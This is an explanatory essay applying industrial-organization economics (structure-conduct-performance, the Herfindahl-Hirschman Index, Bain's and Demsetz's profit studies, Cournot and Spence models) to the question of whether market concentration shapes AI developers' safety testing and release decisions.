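# Market structure and safety conduct in the AI industry

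## What market structure is, and why it might matter for AI safety

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how markets are structured and how firms behave in them. One of its oldest questions is whether the number of sellers in a market affects how they behave. For artificial intelligence, the question is whether having only a few firms build, host and supply advanced AI affects how carefully they do it. These firms are the frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), the cloud providers that rent out computing power, and the chipmakers that supply the processors.

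Whether the number of AI firms affects how careful they are about safety matters for competition policy. If it does, an authority that blocks a merger or breaks up a company is also making safety policy, even if unintentionally. If it has little effect, the authority can focus on prices and leave safety to liability law and direct regulation.

### Structure, conduct and performance

The economist Edward Mason and his student Joe Bain, both at Harvard in the 1930s, developed the standard framework for studying market structure and its effects, the structure-conduct-performance (SCP) paradigm. *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of the Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm* (Panhans, 2024) explains that, in their view, technical conditions determine a market's structure, which in turn influences what firms do and how the market turns out.

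In a town's grocery market, structure is what any one shop has to accept as given, at least for some years: how many shops there are, how large they are, how different they seem to shoppers, and whether a chain owns its warehouses, which economists call vertical integration. Structure also includes barriers to entry, meaning anything that lets established firms earn high profits without drawing in new rivals, such as a shortage of building plots. Conduct is what the shops choose to do, such as what they charge, whether they undercut a newcomer until it closes, and how often they check the refrigerators. Performance is the result for the town, including the price of bread, the owners' profits, and the number of people who get food poisoning.

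The history of grocery stores in Bain's 1959 textbook complicates the chain of causes. Supermarket chains hardly existed in the United States in the 1920s, but they were everywhere by the 1950s. Bain attributed their growth mostly to efficiency. They could sell at 10 to 15 per cent below independent shops' prices and still make a profit, and the competition pushed small shops to become more efficient too. The conduct and technology of some firms had therefore changed the market structure that all of them faced. Economists call such a structure endogenous because it results from firms' efficiency, strategy or technology, so an analyst cannot treat it as a first cause.

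AI has the same complication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5 times a year since 2020. This cost is a barrier to entry, but it is also a fact about the technology, and it might explain both why there are few developers and why they behave as they do.

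### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

Four equal firms hold 25 per cent each, so the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. Two equal firms hold 50 per cent each, which gives 2 × 50² = 5,000. In general, the index for N equal firms is 10,000/N. It approaches zero in a market with many tiny sellers and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly.

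For a given number of firms, unequal shares raise the HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which score 2,600. Four equal firms would score 2,500, and the 100-point difference is the number of firms times the variance of their shares (4 × 25). Inequality can matter more than the number of firms. Four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 5,200, while two equal firms score 5,000.

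American antitrust agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. A market with five equal firms scores 2,000, which is highly concentrated, and one with six scores 1,667, which is moderately concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points. If two of four equal firms merged, the index would rise by 1,250 points, from 2,500 to 3,750.

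Market shares have two limits as a measure of the AI industry. First, under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's merger guidelines, the agencies calculate shares within a "relevant market", and it isn't obvious what that market is for AI. The same firms could have quite different shares of chatbot users, revenue from business customers and computing power. Second, market shares are a poor guide to which firms are ahead in capability, which may be what matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people in a race choose between safe and unsafe development, and traces the unsafe choice to falling behind. Two markets with the same HHI could contain very different numbers of firms that feel they are losing.

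### What counts as safety conduct

Safety conduct is what a developer does about the risks of its models: testing, safeguards, security, disclosure, and delay or refusal of training or release. It is the AI counterpart of checking the refrigerators. Outsiders can observe some of it:

- safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it will manage risk as its models improve (12 companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues)
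- test results that a developer publishes with a model, and reports by outside evaluators
- safeguards on the released product, such as refusals of dangerous requests or restrictions on who gets access
- bounties for people who find and report vulnerabilities
- announced delays, pauses and cancelled releases
- disclosures of incidents

Developers know which safety problems came up during training and how their models did on internal tests, but they often publish little of this. Outsiders rarely learn how many staff or how much computing power went to safety, or how close a release decision was. This makes what companies do publish hard to interpret. A long safety framework takes little effort to write, and a company that discloses many incidents may just be looking harder for them than others are.

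Bain had a similar problem with prices and collusion. Conduct was so hard to see in his data that he correlated structure directly with performance, leaving "conduct substantially unascertained", and learned what he could about conduct from case studies of single industries such as light bulbs and steel. His best-known result, that highly concentrated industries earned higher profits, came from that correlation. The same method is mostly unavailable for AI because the worst harms at issue are rare or have not happened, so there is no series of performance figures to compare with the number of firms. Researchers therefore have to study conduct case by case, with incomplete evidence.

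### Why care falls short under any structure

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the expected harm from its model by $100 million, but the developer would bear only $10 million of that harm, through damages and lost customers. The other $90 million is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The testing would be well worth it for society, but the company would lose $10 million by doing it.

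The general version takes one line. Let a developer choose a level of care $x$ that costs $c(x)$, let expected harm $H(x)$ fall as care rises, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the harm that the developer itself bears. It will add care until

$$c'(x) = -\lambda H'(x)$$

whereas the efficient level, at which the last dollar of precaution prevents exactly a dollar of harm, is where $c'(x) = -H'(x)$. With $\lambda$ below one, and with each further step of care costing more and preventing less, the developer stops too early. The number of firms appears in neither condition. A monopolist with a small $\lambda$ underinvests, and so does one firm among twenty.

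There are several reasons to expect a small $\lambda$ for AI. Bengio and colleagues point to harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. They give the example of a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims bear the harm. It is also unclear how well existing liability law fits such harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it owns less than it might owe. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only $50 billion. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also distinguishes product accidents, where market forces add to liability as a reason to take care, from accidents outside the product relationship. Market forces discipline firms much less for accidents of the latter kind, because the victims are not customers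 who can stop buying the product.

Structure can still change the size of the gap through $c$, since a month's delay costs more when a close rival will pick up the waiting customers. It can also do so through $\lambda$, but in two opposing ways. Rivalry gives unhappy customers somewhere else to go, so a firm loses more by harming them. But rivals also share a reputation. Trout discusses the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, would do to the whole industry. A sole seller would bear all of that damage, while one firm among many would bear only part of it. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether more firms means less care.

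### Structural risk

In AI governance, the idea that the situation of AI developers might itself be dangerous is called structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting all AI risks into misuse (someone uses a system maliciously) and accidents (a system behaves in ways nobody intended). Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. A structural perspective looks further back, at how technology shapes people's environment and incentives, and at how those incentives shape decisions about the technology. Structural risk can therefore arise even when nobody acts maliciously and no system malfunctions.

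They distinguish the structural perspective from the misuse and accident perspectives, in which one asks what would have happened if a particular person had been less malicious or more competent. The structural perspective is based on the assumption that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

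Their main example is an Uber test vehicle that struck and killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the vehicle's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

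Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" broadly, for anything from nuclear deterrence to career pressure. Market structure is one narrower source of structural risk. Suppose that three developers are about equally advanced, and one of them holds back a risky model for two months. If a rival releases something equivalent in the meantime, the cautious firm loses customers and the world is little safer. If the cautious firm were a year ahead of everyone, the same delay would postpone the risk. On this reasoning, the number and closeness of competitors determine how much one company's caution reduces risk. AI may also change the market its developers compete in by favouring large companies through increasing returns to scale.

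### What researchers say about competition

Bengio and colleagues describe the usual worry that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. A developer that delays a release for more testing, for example, risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Bengio and colleagues also say that governments may hesitate to slow domestic developers if other countries do not slow theirs.

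There is less evidence for this than its prominence would suggest. The works cited are mostly formal models of development races, along with a review of companies' safety research and a paper on cooperation between developers. The passage gives no measurement of how safety work varies with the number of rivals, and its claims are hedged with "may" and "risks". It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom, though it finds limited evidence that the measures work in the long run.

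Other researchers are divided, sometimes within one document. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in which a panel answers in rounds) of 272 experts, includes one comment that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable, and another that developers will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island because of the backlash. Both comments are only informed opinions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a possible collective-action problem, in which each firm acts reasonably but the group ends up less safe. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety and that researchers have to establish the effect in each setting.

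Competition helps safety in the model presented in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), where one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms that build on it. Competition generally leads these downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its own safety work. The effect of market structure on safety may therefore differ between layers of the same industry.

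*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some AI safety researchers think a small number of developers is easier to monitor. This argument for having few developers does not depend on competitive pressure. The paper cautions against trusting market leaders for this reason, because they still have a profit motive, which can conflict with their stated goal of putting safety first.

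### Three accounts and what each expects to see

If market structure determines safety conduct, firms in similar market positions should behave similarly, whatever their founders believe. Two leading developers with similar market shares and rivals would test their models for about as long and release them under about the same conditions. Their conduct should also change when the structure does, for instance after a strong competitor enters or two firms merge. A lasting difference between similarly placed firms would be evidence against this account, as would a large change in the market that didn't change how firms behaved.

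On the strategy account, a firm's safety conduct depends on its leadership, its governance, or its judgement that a reputation for safety will be profitable. If so, firms in the same market should differ persistently in how they behave. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares OpenAI, Google and Microsoft under competitive pressure, reports a difference of roughly this kind. Microsoft had formal review processes before the recent surge in generative AI, and conflict over governance is less visible there than at the other two. This is suggestive, but Microsoft's conflicts might only have been less public. The three companies' commercial positions also differ, since Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing and much else besides models.

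On the technology account, developers respond to what their models can do and to what has gone wrong. Their safety conduct should then change with capabilities and incidents, even when market structure does not. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies cited a capability as the reason for the safeguards and did not mention a merger or new entrant.

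Even so, the structure and strategy accounts also fit that episode. Several firms did much the same thing, as the structure account predicts for firms in similar positions. They were also following policies they had chosen to write, which an advocate of the strategy account would give the most weight. The Uber crash fits all three accounts too. Fear of comparison with competitors is a market pressure, the chief executive's doubts about the unit were a matter of one firm's strategy, and the oversensitive brake was an engineering problem. Most cases fit two or three accounts at once. Comparing similarly placed firms that acted differently helps to separate the accounts, as does comparing one firm's conduct before and after a change in its market when its models had barely changed. Such comparisons are scarce in AI because new rivals, capabilities and incidents have tended to arrive together.

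## Bain's studies of concentration and profit

### From case studies to statistics

Until the 1930s, economists mostly studied industries one at a time. Panhans describes courses and papers on utilities, trusts or agriculture that were detailed but shared little theory. In 1933 Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson each published a book about markets that lie between perfect competition, in which no seller can influence the price, and pure monopoly. Mason, Chamberlin's colleague at Harvard, wanted to study such markets empirically, by looking at firms in their actual markets.

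His group started with case studies, and *Classical and Neoclassical Elements in Industrial Organization* (Glick and Ochoa, 1988) partly traces the SCP paradigm to them. Many industry studies of the time were whole books and relied on documents that antitrust cases had made public. *Industrial Economics* (Schmalensee, 1988) still considers them a rich source of examples, such as how price leadership developed among American cigarette makers. But a study of one industry can't show whether concentrated industries in general earn more than others.

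Bain took his doctorate at Harvard in 1940 and then moved to Berkeley. In the early 1950s he began to compare many industries at once, which seemed likely to produce general results faster and with less room for the researcher's judgement. This became the field's standard method for about two decades.

### The 42 industries

Bain (1951), in *Relation of Profit Rate to Industry Concentration*, tested whether firms in concentrated industries earn higher profits. According to Pautler (1982), in *A Review of the Economic Basis for Broad-Based Horizontal Merger Policy*, Bain studied 42 American manufacturing industries from 1936 to 1940. He measured concentration by the combined market share of the eight largest firms, and profit by the leading firms' average after-tax profit as a percentage of equity, the owners' stake in the company.

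He then split the industries into two groups. The average annual profit rate was 11.8 per cent of equity in industries where the eight largest firms held 70 per cent of the market or more, and 7.5 per cent in the others. Panhans reports these figures from Bain's 1959 textbook. Bain published a corrigendum to the article in the journal's next issue, so numbers quoted from the first printing may differ a little.

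The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but within each group Bain found hardly any relationship between concentration and profit. An industry with 95 per cent concentration did not reliably earn more than one with 75 per cent. He tentatively concluded that there might be a critical level of concentration, above which firms usually manage to price like monopolists and below which markets are close to competitive. Many later studies found no such threshold.

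Bain's threshold doesn't correspond to a single HHI value, because markets with the same eight-firm share can have very different HHIs. If eight firms hold 8.75 per cent each and tiny sellers hold the rest, the eight-firm share is 70 per cent and the HHI is only a little above 600. If one firm holds 63 per cent and the next seven hold 1 per cent each, the eight-firm share is again 70 per cent, but the HHI is about 4,000.

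There were other reasons for caution, some of which Bain gave himself:

- The years 1936 to 1940 were unusual. Gort and Singamsetti (1976), in *Concentration and Profit Rates*, suggest that the result may largely reflect how strongly different industries reacted to the business cycle. They add that Bain had to assign each firm to its main industry however diversified it was, which may have made the relationship look weaker than it was.
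- Theories of competition among a few sellers predict high prices, and high prices need not mean high profits. Glick and Ochoa point out that standard theory links monopoly to the profit margin on sales and has no comparable link to the rate of profit on assets. Bain had no data on margins. He knew about the problem, having written an article in 1941 on the accounting profit rate as a measure of monopoly power.
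- Forty-two industries is a small sample. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, used a larger one in 1963 and found no significant relationship for 1938 to 1950, although he did find one in 16 industries that overlapped with a later sample of Bain's. Leonard Weiss, who reviewed this literature, blamed wartime price controls for Stigler's result. Stigler's own data for the early to mid-1950s showed a positive correlation.

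Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that concentration causes higher profits. Harold Demsetz later argued that efficient firms both grow large and earn more, which would produce Bain's result without any monopoly pricing.

### Barriers to entry

High profits should attract new firms that push prices back down, so concentration can keep profits high for years only if there are barriers to entry. In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), Bain counted as a barrier anything that puts an entrant at a disadvantage, and he examined three sources of disadvantage. Established firms may have lower costs at any scale, for instance because they own the best ore or the key patents. Buyers may prefer the brands they know. Production may also be cheap only on a large scale, so an entrant has to raise a lot of capital and win a large part of the market at once.

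Stigler used a narrower definition, under which something is a barrier only if it imposes a cost on entrants that established firms do not bear. The cost of developing a state-of-the-art AI model is a barrier in Bain's sense, but not in Stigler's if the established developers have to spend as much on each new model.

For the statistical part of the book, Bain graded the barriers in 20 industries as "very high", "substantial", or "moderate to low". He compared profits across the grades for 1936–40 and again for 1947–51. Industries with very high barriers earned distinctly more than those with substantial ones, while the gap between the lower two grades was smaller. Industries with very high barriers also earned the most among the highly concentrated industries, though Bain did not test that difference for statistical significance.

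Michael Mann repeated the study in 1966 with data on 30 industries from the 1950s and found much the same pattern. He and Bain attributed the small gap lower down to new competition. Where entry is easy, a few large firms can charge high prices for a while, but those prices soon attract new competitors. A weakness of both studies is that the researchers assigned the grades by judgement. A researcher who already knows that an industry is very profitable may be more likely to see high barriers around it, and Mann conceded that he might have put some industries in the wrong grade.

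### Two routes from few firms to high prices

The simplest theory behind Bain's result dates from 1838. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, N firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price then settles at whatever level sells the total. Producing one more unit brings in the price of that unit, but it also lowers the price slightly on everything else the firm sells. A firm therefore expands only until

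$$P(Q) + q_i P'(Q) = MC_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the firm's output, $Q$ is total output, $P(Q)$ is the price, $P'(Q)$ is the (negative) change in price when output rises by one unit, and $MC_i$ is the firm's marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit. Let $s_i = q_i/Q$ be the firm's market share as a fraction, and let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Rearranging gives the firm's price-cost margin:

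$$\frac{P - MC_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{\varepsilon}$$

Weighting each firm's margin by its market share and adding up gives

$$\sum_i s_i \, \frac{P - MC_i}{P} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\varepsilon} = \frac{H}{\varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is the HHI as a fraction, so that 2,500 points become 0.25. If the elasticity is 2, four equal firms have an average margin of 0.25/2, or 12.5 per cent of the price. Two equal firms have a margin of 25 per cent, and twenty have one of 2.5 per cent. Nobody colludes in this model. Large firms simply hold back more, because a lower price costs them more on the units they already sell.

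The middle equation also supports Demsetz's objection. At a given price, a firm with lower marginal cost has both a higher margin and a larger share. Costs and demand determine both concentration and margins, so the formula relates the two without implying that one causes the other.

Cournot's margins rise smoothly with the HHI, whereas Bain found a jump. Tacit collusion fits a jump better. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Suppose that N equal firms share a monopoly profit of $\pi$ in each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes all of $\pi$ once, and a price war then leaves everyone with nothing. If a dollar in the next period is worth $\delta$ dollars today, sharing is worth $\pi/[N(1-\delta)]$ to each firm. It beats undercutting when

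$$\delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

The minimum $\delta$ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain with fewer firms, and Pautler adds that a cheater is also more likely to be caught when there are few sellers. Collusion still isn't certain, because the Folk Theorem in game theory shows that almost any division of profits can be stable if firms are patient enough and the game goes on long enough, including outcomes with fierce competition.

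With the elasticity still at 2, the margin in the Cournot example depends on how the four equal firms behave. If they compete so hard that the price falls to marginal cost, the margin is zero. If they behave as Cournot assumed, it is 12.5 per cent, and if they collude perfectly, it is 50 per cent. The HHI is 2,500 in all three cases. Schmalensee describes how economists later tried to estimate the intensity of rivalry within single industries because they could not infer it from the number of firms.

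### Conduct, efficiency and the merger guidelines

Bain admitted that his statistics left out conduct, and McKie (1972), in *Industrial Organization*, confirms that this was normal in the field. Researchers usually related market structure directly to performance, and McKie thought they paid too little attention to how firms behaved.

Bain's case studies suggested that where a few sellers held nearly the whole market, firms tended to take account of one another without colluding. Where there was evidence of collusion, the collusion was usually imperfect. Barriers to entry had little systematic effect on conduct. These findings are a weak basis for predicting the safety conduct of AI developers.

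Bain also accepted that large firms could be more efficient, as his account of the supermarkets shows. He thought policy should normally tolerate mergers and growth that lowered costs. He wanted to repeal the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricted the discounts large buyers could get, and he complained of laws "limiting competition in order to preserve competitors".

Bain did not think efficiency required the concentration he saw in many industries. Peltzman (1977) cites estimates by both Bain and Stigler that a steel firm could reach an efficient size with about 2 per cent of national steel output. If those estimates are right, breaking up a large steel company would sacrifice little efficiency. Frontier AI may be different, because much of the cost of developing a model is the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

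Bain's work implied that policy should act on market structure directly. He complained that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, targeted conduct, so the government had to prove that a monopolist had excluded its rivals. He suggested making monopolistic structures generally illegal, however they arose. Carl Kaysen and Donald Turner, both members of the Harvard circle, made similar proposals in a 1959 book. Congress did not adopt them, but Turner became head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1965 and issued its first Merger Guidelines in 1968.

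The 1968 guidelines set out simple rules, mainly about market shares, and gave little weight to efficiency as a defence. Pautler says it was traditional policy to investigate a merger between two firms with 5 per cent of the market each. Such a merger adds 50 points to the HHI, half the increase needed to trigger the agencies' current presumption against mergers in highly concentrated markets. In the same year, a White House task force's Neal Report went further, proposing a law to break up concentrated industries until the four largest firms held less than half of the market and no firm held more than about 12 per cent. Each industry would then need at least nine firms.

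In Pautler's judgement, the guidelines seemed well supported at the time. Most studies had found that profits rose with concentration, and few economists had yet disputed that market power was the cause. Pautler notes that Bain had been careful to call his results tentative, but that for at least 15 years nobody much emphasized his qualifications.

### From prices to safety

Both theories predict that fewer firms mean higher prices, or at least not lower ones. There is no equally simple prediction for safety, and the evidence doesn't supply one. McKie reports that economists had studied the relation between structure and profit extensively but knew less about other measures of performance, such as technical progress.

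The usual argument that concentration helps safety is that firms with high margins can afford more testing. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that spends more on testing than its customers will pay for makes a loss and eventually closes, while a firm with a margin of 25 per cent can afford the testing. But a monopolist that only wants profit will still stop spending on safety when another dollar of care saves it less than a dollar. A high margin helps only if the managers want something besides profit, or if fear of bankruptcy had kept them from making a worthwhile investment. They may also waste the money. Pautler mentions a theory that monopolists let their costs drift upwards because no competitor forces them to be efficient.

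McKie notes that large firms in concentrated markets have a relatively wide range of options. If this slack matters, differences between the firms' leaders and strategies should explain more of each firm's safety conduct, and market structure should explain less.

The opposite worry is that a firm without rivals will let quality slip. Michael Spence, in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), showed that a monopolist may supply either too little quality or too much. The reason is that a seller who charges everyone the same price has to set it by the buyer who is closest to walking away. Let $P(x,q)$ be what the x-th buyer will pay at quality $q$, with buyers in order from keenest to least keen, and let $P_q$ be the extra amount that a buyer will pay for slightly higher quality. With $x$ buyers, and a cost of $C_q$ for the improvement, the best quality for society satisfies

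$$\int_0^x P_q(v,q)\,dv = C_q$$

while the monopolist chooses the quality at which

$$x \, P_q(x,q) = C_q$$

The improvement's value to society should be measured by adding up what it is worth to every buyer, but the monopolist multiplies what it is worth to the last buyer by the number of buyers.

Suppose a sole seller of an AI model has three possible customers and can make the model more reliable for $40. Serving an extra customer costs nothing, and everyone pays the same price.

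| | Before the upgrade | After it, if the hospital cares most | After it, if the school cares most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital would pay | $130 | $180 | $135 |
| Law firm would pay | $120 | $150 | $125 |
| School would pay | $100 | $105 | $125 |
| Most profitable price | $100 | $105 | $125 |
| Revenue | $300 | $315 | $375 |
| Added value to the three buyers | – | $85 | $35 |

If the hospital cares most about reliability, the upgrade costs $40 and is worth $85 to the customers, but the seller doesn't make it because it raises revenue by only $15. If the school cares most, perhaps because it was already hesitating over safety, the upgrade is worth only $35 to the customers, but the seller makes it because it raises revenue by $75. Which case applies to a real AI product depends on whether the customers closest to leaving care more or less about safety than the rest.

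Spence compared a monopolist with the social optimum, so his result doesn't show that several competing firms would do better. It also covers only the quality that buyers care about. If a model helps someone attack a third party, the harm may not affect what any customer will pay, in which case $P_q$ is zero for the safeguard that would have prevented it. Market power can still reduce such harm indirectly if the harm grows with use, because higher prices mean less use, but not if a single release is enough to cause the harm. In Cournot's model with a straight-line demand curve and equal, constant marginal costs, total output is $N/(N+1)$ of the competitive level. Going from four firms to two lowers output from 80 to about 67 per cent of that level, which cuts the harm by a sixth if it is proportional to use.

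Collusion can also make safety either better or worse. Suppose two developers are each considering a testing programme that costs $10 million. If customers notice testing, a developer that tests alone takes $15 million of profit from its rival. Both will therefore test, and neither will gain customers. They could save $20 million between them by agreeing not to test, much as the members of a cartel avoid a price war.

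Suppose instead that customers don't notice testing, but that each developer's testing programme makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $6 million to each developer. Neither will spend $10 million on testing to gain $6 million. If they agree that both will test, each spends $10 million and gains $12 million. An antitrust authority that banned all agreements about testing would protect safety in the first market but harm it in this one.

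## Demsetz's test and the IBM trial

Bain's correlation between concentration and profit has two main explanations, which support opposite policies. If a few firms earn high profits because they avoid competing with each other, breaking them up should lower prices. If they earn high profits because they produce more cheaply than anyone else, breaking them up would raise costs.

### How efficiency could produce Bain's result

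In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973), the economist Harold Demsetz argued for the efficiency explanation. According to the Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, he got the idea when someone at a University of Chicago club remarked that General Motors was the only car company making money. If so, concentration alone couldn't explain its profits, because Ford and Chrysler sold cars in the same concentrated market.

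Demsetz's argument starts with a firm that finds a cheaper method or a better product. If its rivals can't copy it quickly, the firm earns more on each sale and takes customers from them. The industry then becomes both more concentrated and more profitable, although nobody has colluded or kept anyone out.

An example shows why Bain's data could not separate this from weak competition. Suppose four firms make an identical product for $30 a unit, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm chooses its output as in Cournot's model. The market becomes more concentrated if one firm closes, or if one firm learns to make the product for $10 a unit.

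| | Four equal firms | One firm closes | One firm cuts its cost to $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 2,500 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Price | $44 | $47.50 | $40 |
| Total profit of the industry | $784 | $919 | $1,200 |
| Profit of each firm with a cost of $30 | $196 | $306 | $100 |

Concentration and total profit rise in both cases, but the ordinary firms gain in the case where the price rises and lose in the case where it falls. In his test, Demsetz looked at the ordinary firms' profits. If large firms collude to raise prices, small firms in the same industry can charge those prices too, so they should earn more than small firms elsewhere.

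### What the small firms earned

Demsetz used American tax data on 95 industries in 1963. He grouped the industries by the combined market share of their four largest firms, and the firms by their assets. The average rates of return, in per cent, were:

| Share of the four largest firms | Industries | Assets under $0.5 million | $0.5–5 million | $5–50 million | Over $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
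| 10–20% | 14 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| 20–30% | 22 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 30–40% | 24 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| 40–50% | 21 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 50–60% | 11 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Over 60% | 3 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 23.1 |

The smallest firms earned no more in concentrated industries than elsewhere, and the middle groups earned only slightly more. The largest firms earned far more, which is what Demsetz expected if they had lower costs. But the figure of 23.1 per cent comes from only three industries. Among the 81 industries where the top four firms held less than half the market, the largest firms' returns showed no upward trend.

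Pautler describes several attempts to check the result. Bond and Greenberg found in 1976 that concentration no longer predicted profits in Demsetz's data once they accounted for how much each industry advertised. This could mean that brand advertising keeps out entrants and that the profits are not simply a reward for efficiency. In 1978, Carter compared the top four firms with the next four in each of more than 600 narrower industries. This avoided a weakness of Demsetz's asset classes, since a firm with $50 million in assets could be a giant in one industry and a minor producer in another. The leaders had higher margins in more concentrated industries, but concentration had no clear effect on the followers' margins, which supports Demsetz. Michael Porter found in 1979 that the leaders were not the most profitable firms in many consumer-goods industries, though he studied only 38 industries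 and defined them crudely.

Sam Peltzman largely sided with Demsetz, but his *The Gains and Losses from Industrial Concentration* (1977) raised a more basic objection, that large firms might have lower costs and also collude. Suppose the large firms can produce for $10 but tacitly keep the price at $30, and the small firms' costs, including a normal return on their capital, are also $30. The small firms survive but earn only that normal return. The profit figures look just like Demsetz's, but customers pay up to $20 too much.

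Persistent high profits don't settle the matter either. Yale Brozen argued in the early 1970s that the high profits Bain had found in concentrated industries were mostly temporary, since returns there later fell towards the average. Dennis Mueller then sorted 472 companies into eight equal groups by their profitability in 1949 and followed them into the early 1970s. If profitability in 1949 had stopped mattering, a company from the top group would have had a 12.5 per cent chance of being there later. The actual figure was 34 per cent. Barriers to entry could explain this, but so could greater efficiency that rivals were slow to copy.

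Similar problems would arise with safety. Suppose the largest AI developers tested their models more thoroughly than small ones. Weak competition might have given them the time, but good management might equally have made them both large and careful. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could follow Demsetz and look at the smaller developers in the same market. If weak competition makes firms careful, the small ones should be careful too. The comparison would be imperfect, because a small developer trying to catch up may be under more pressure than the leader.

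### Costs and prices

Peltzman tried to measure the effects of concentration on costs and on collusion separately. Let $p$ be the price, $C$ the industry's cost per unit and $M$ its concentration. The total effect of concentration on price is

$$\frac{dp}{dM} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial p}{\partial C}\,\frac{dC}{dM}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of easier collusion at given costs. The second is the change in costs multiplied by the share that firms pass on to customers. Suppose a rise in concentration lets firms charge 2 per cent more at given costs. It also lowers their costs by 10 per cent, which by itself would lower the price by 5 per cent. The price then falls by 3 per cent, and profits rise because costs have fallen further than the price.

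Peltzman found roughly this pattern in 165 American manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1967. Unit costs fell substantially where concentration changed in either direction, but more where it increased. Firms kept some of the savings, and prices still ended up lower. He concluded that concentration raised prices somewhat through collusion, but that the cost effects were so much larger that a general rule against concentrated industries would probably do harm.

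Frederic Scherer, another industrial economist, looked at the histories of many of these industries and disagreed about the cause. Concentration had tended to rise in consumer-goods industries, where companies competed through new products. He thought a successful new product made a company grow fast, and its unit costs fell because it was producing on a larger scale. Peltzman replied that it made little difference to his argument whether a firm had improved its product or its production process. The dispute matters more for the three accounts of safety conduct, because in Scherer's version product strategy and technology cause both concentration and lower costs.

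Later evidence on productivity mostly favours Demsetz. Peltzman (2022), in *Productivity, Prices, and Concentration in Manufacturing*, studied American manufacturing from 1982 to 2012 and found that high and rising concentration went with faster productivity growth. Margins widened mainly because productivity improved, and less because of prices. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that concentration rose most in American industries that invested more heavily in research and information technology, and that output also grew faster where concentration rose more. Both findings are correlations. A new technology could favour large firms and also raise productivity, without the shift towards large firms causing the productivity gain.

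Leonard Weiss, who had helped to build the structural literature, answered the efficiency argument with data on prices. High profits can come from high prices or low costs, but lower costs do not easily explain higher prices. Weiss (1979) reviewed studies from many industries in *Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm and Antitrust* and concluded that concentration raised prices as well as profits.

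Several such studies compared places or transactions within one industry, where the technology was much the same throughout. Pautler's review includes these:

- Donald Hester estimated that a monopoly bank would charge 27 per cent more interest than a bank in a nearly competitive market, and would lend a similar customer 74 per cent less.
- Reuben Kessel studied auctions of tax-exempt bonds in the 1960s. The underwriters' margin fell as the number of bidders rose, up to about seven to ten bidders, after which more made no difference.
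- Howard Marvel found higher petrol prices in more concentrated markets across 22 American cities, especially for the cheaper petrol.
- Landon's study of 120 newspapers partly supports the other side. Advertising rates rose with the leading paper's market share but fell with its circulation, and he concluded that a merger between two morning papers would probably lower them.

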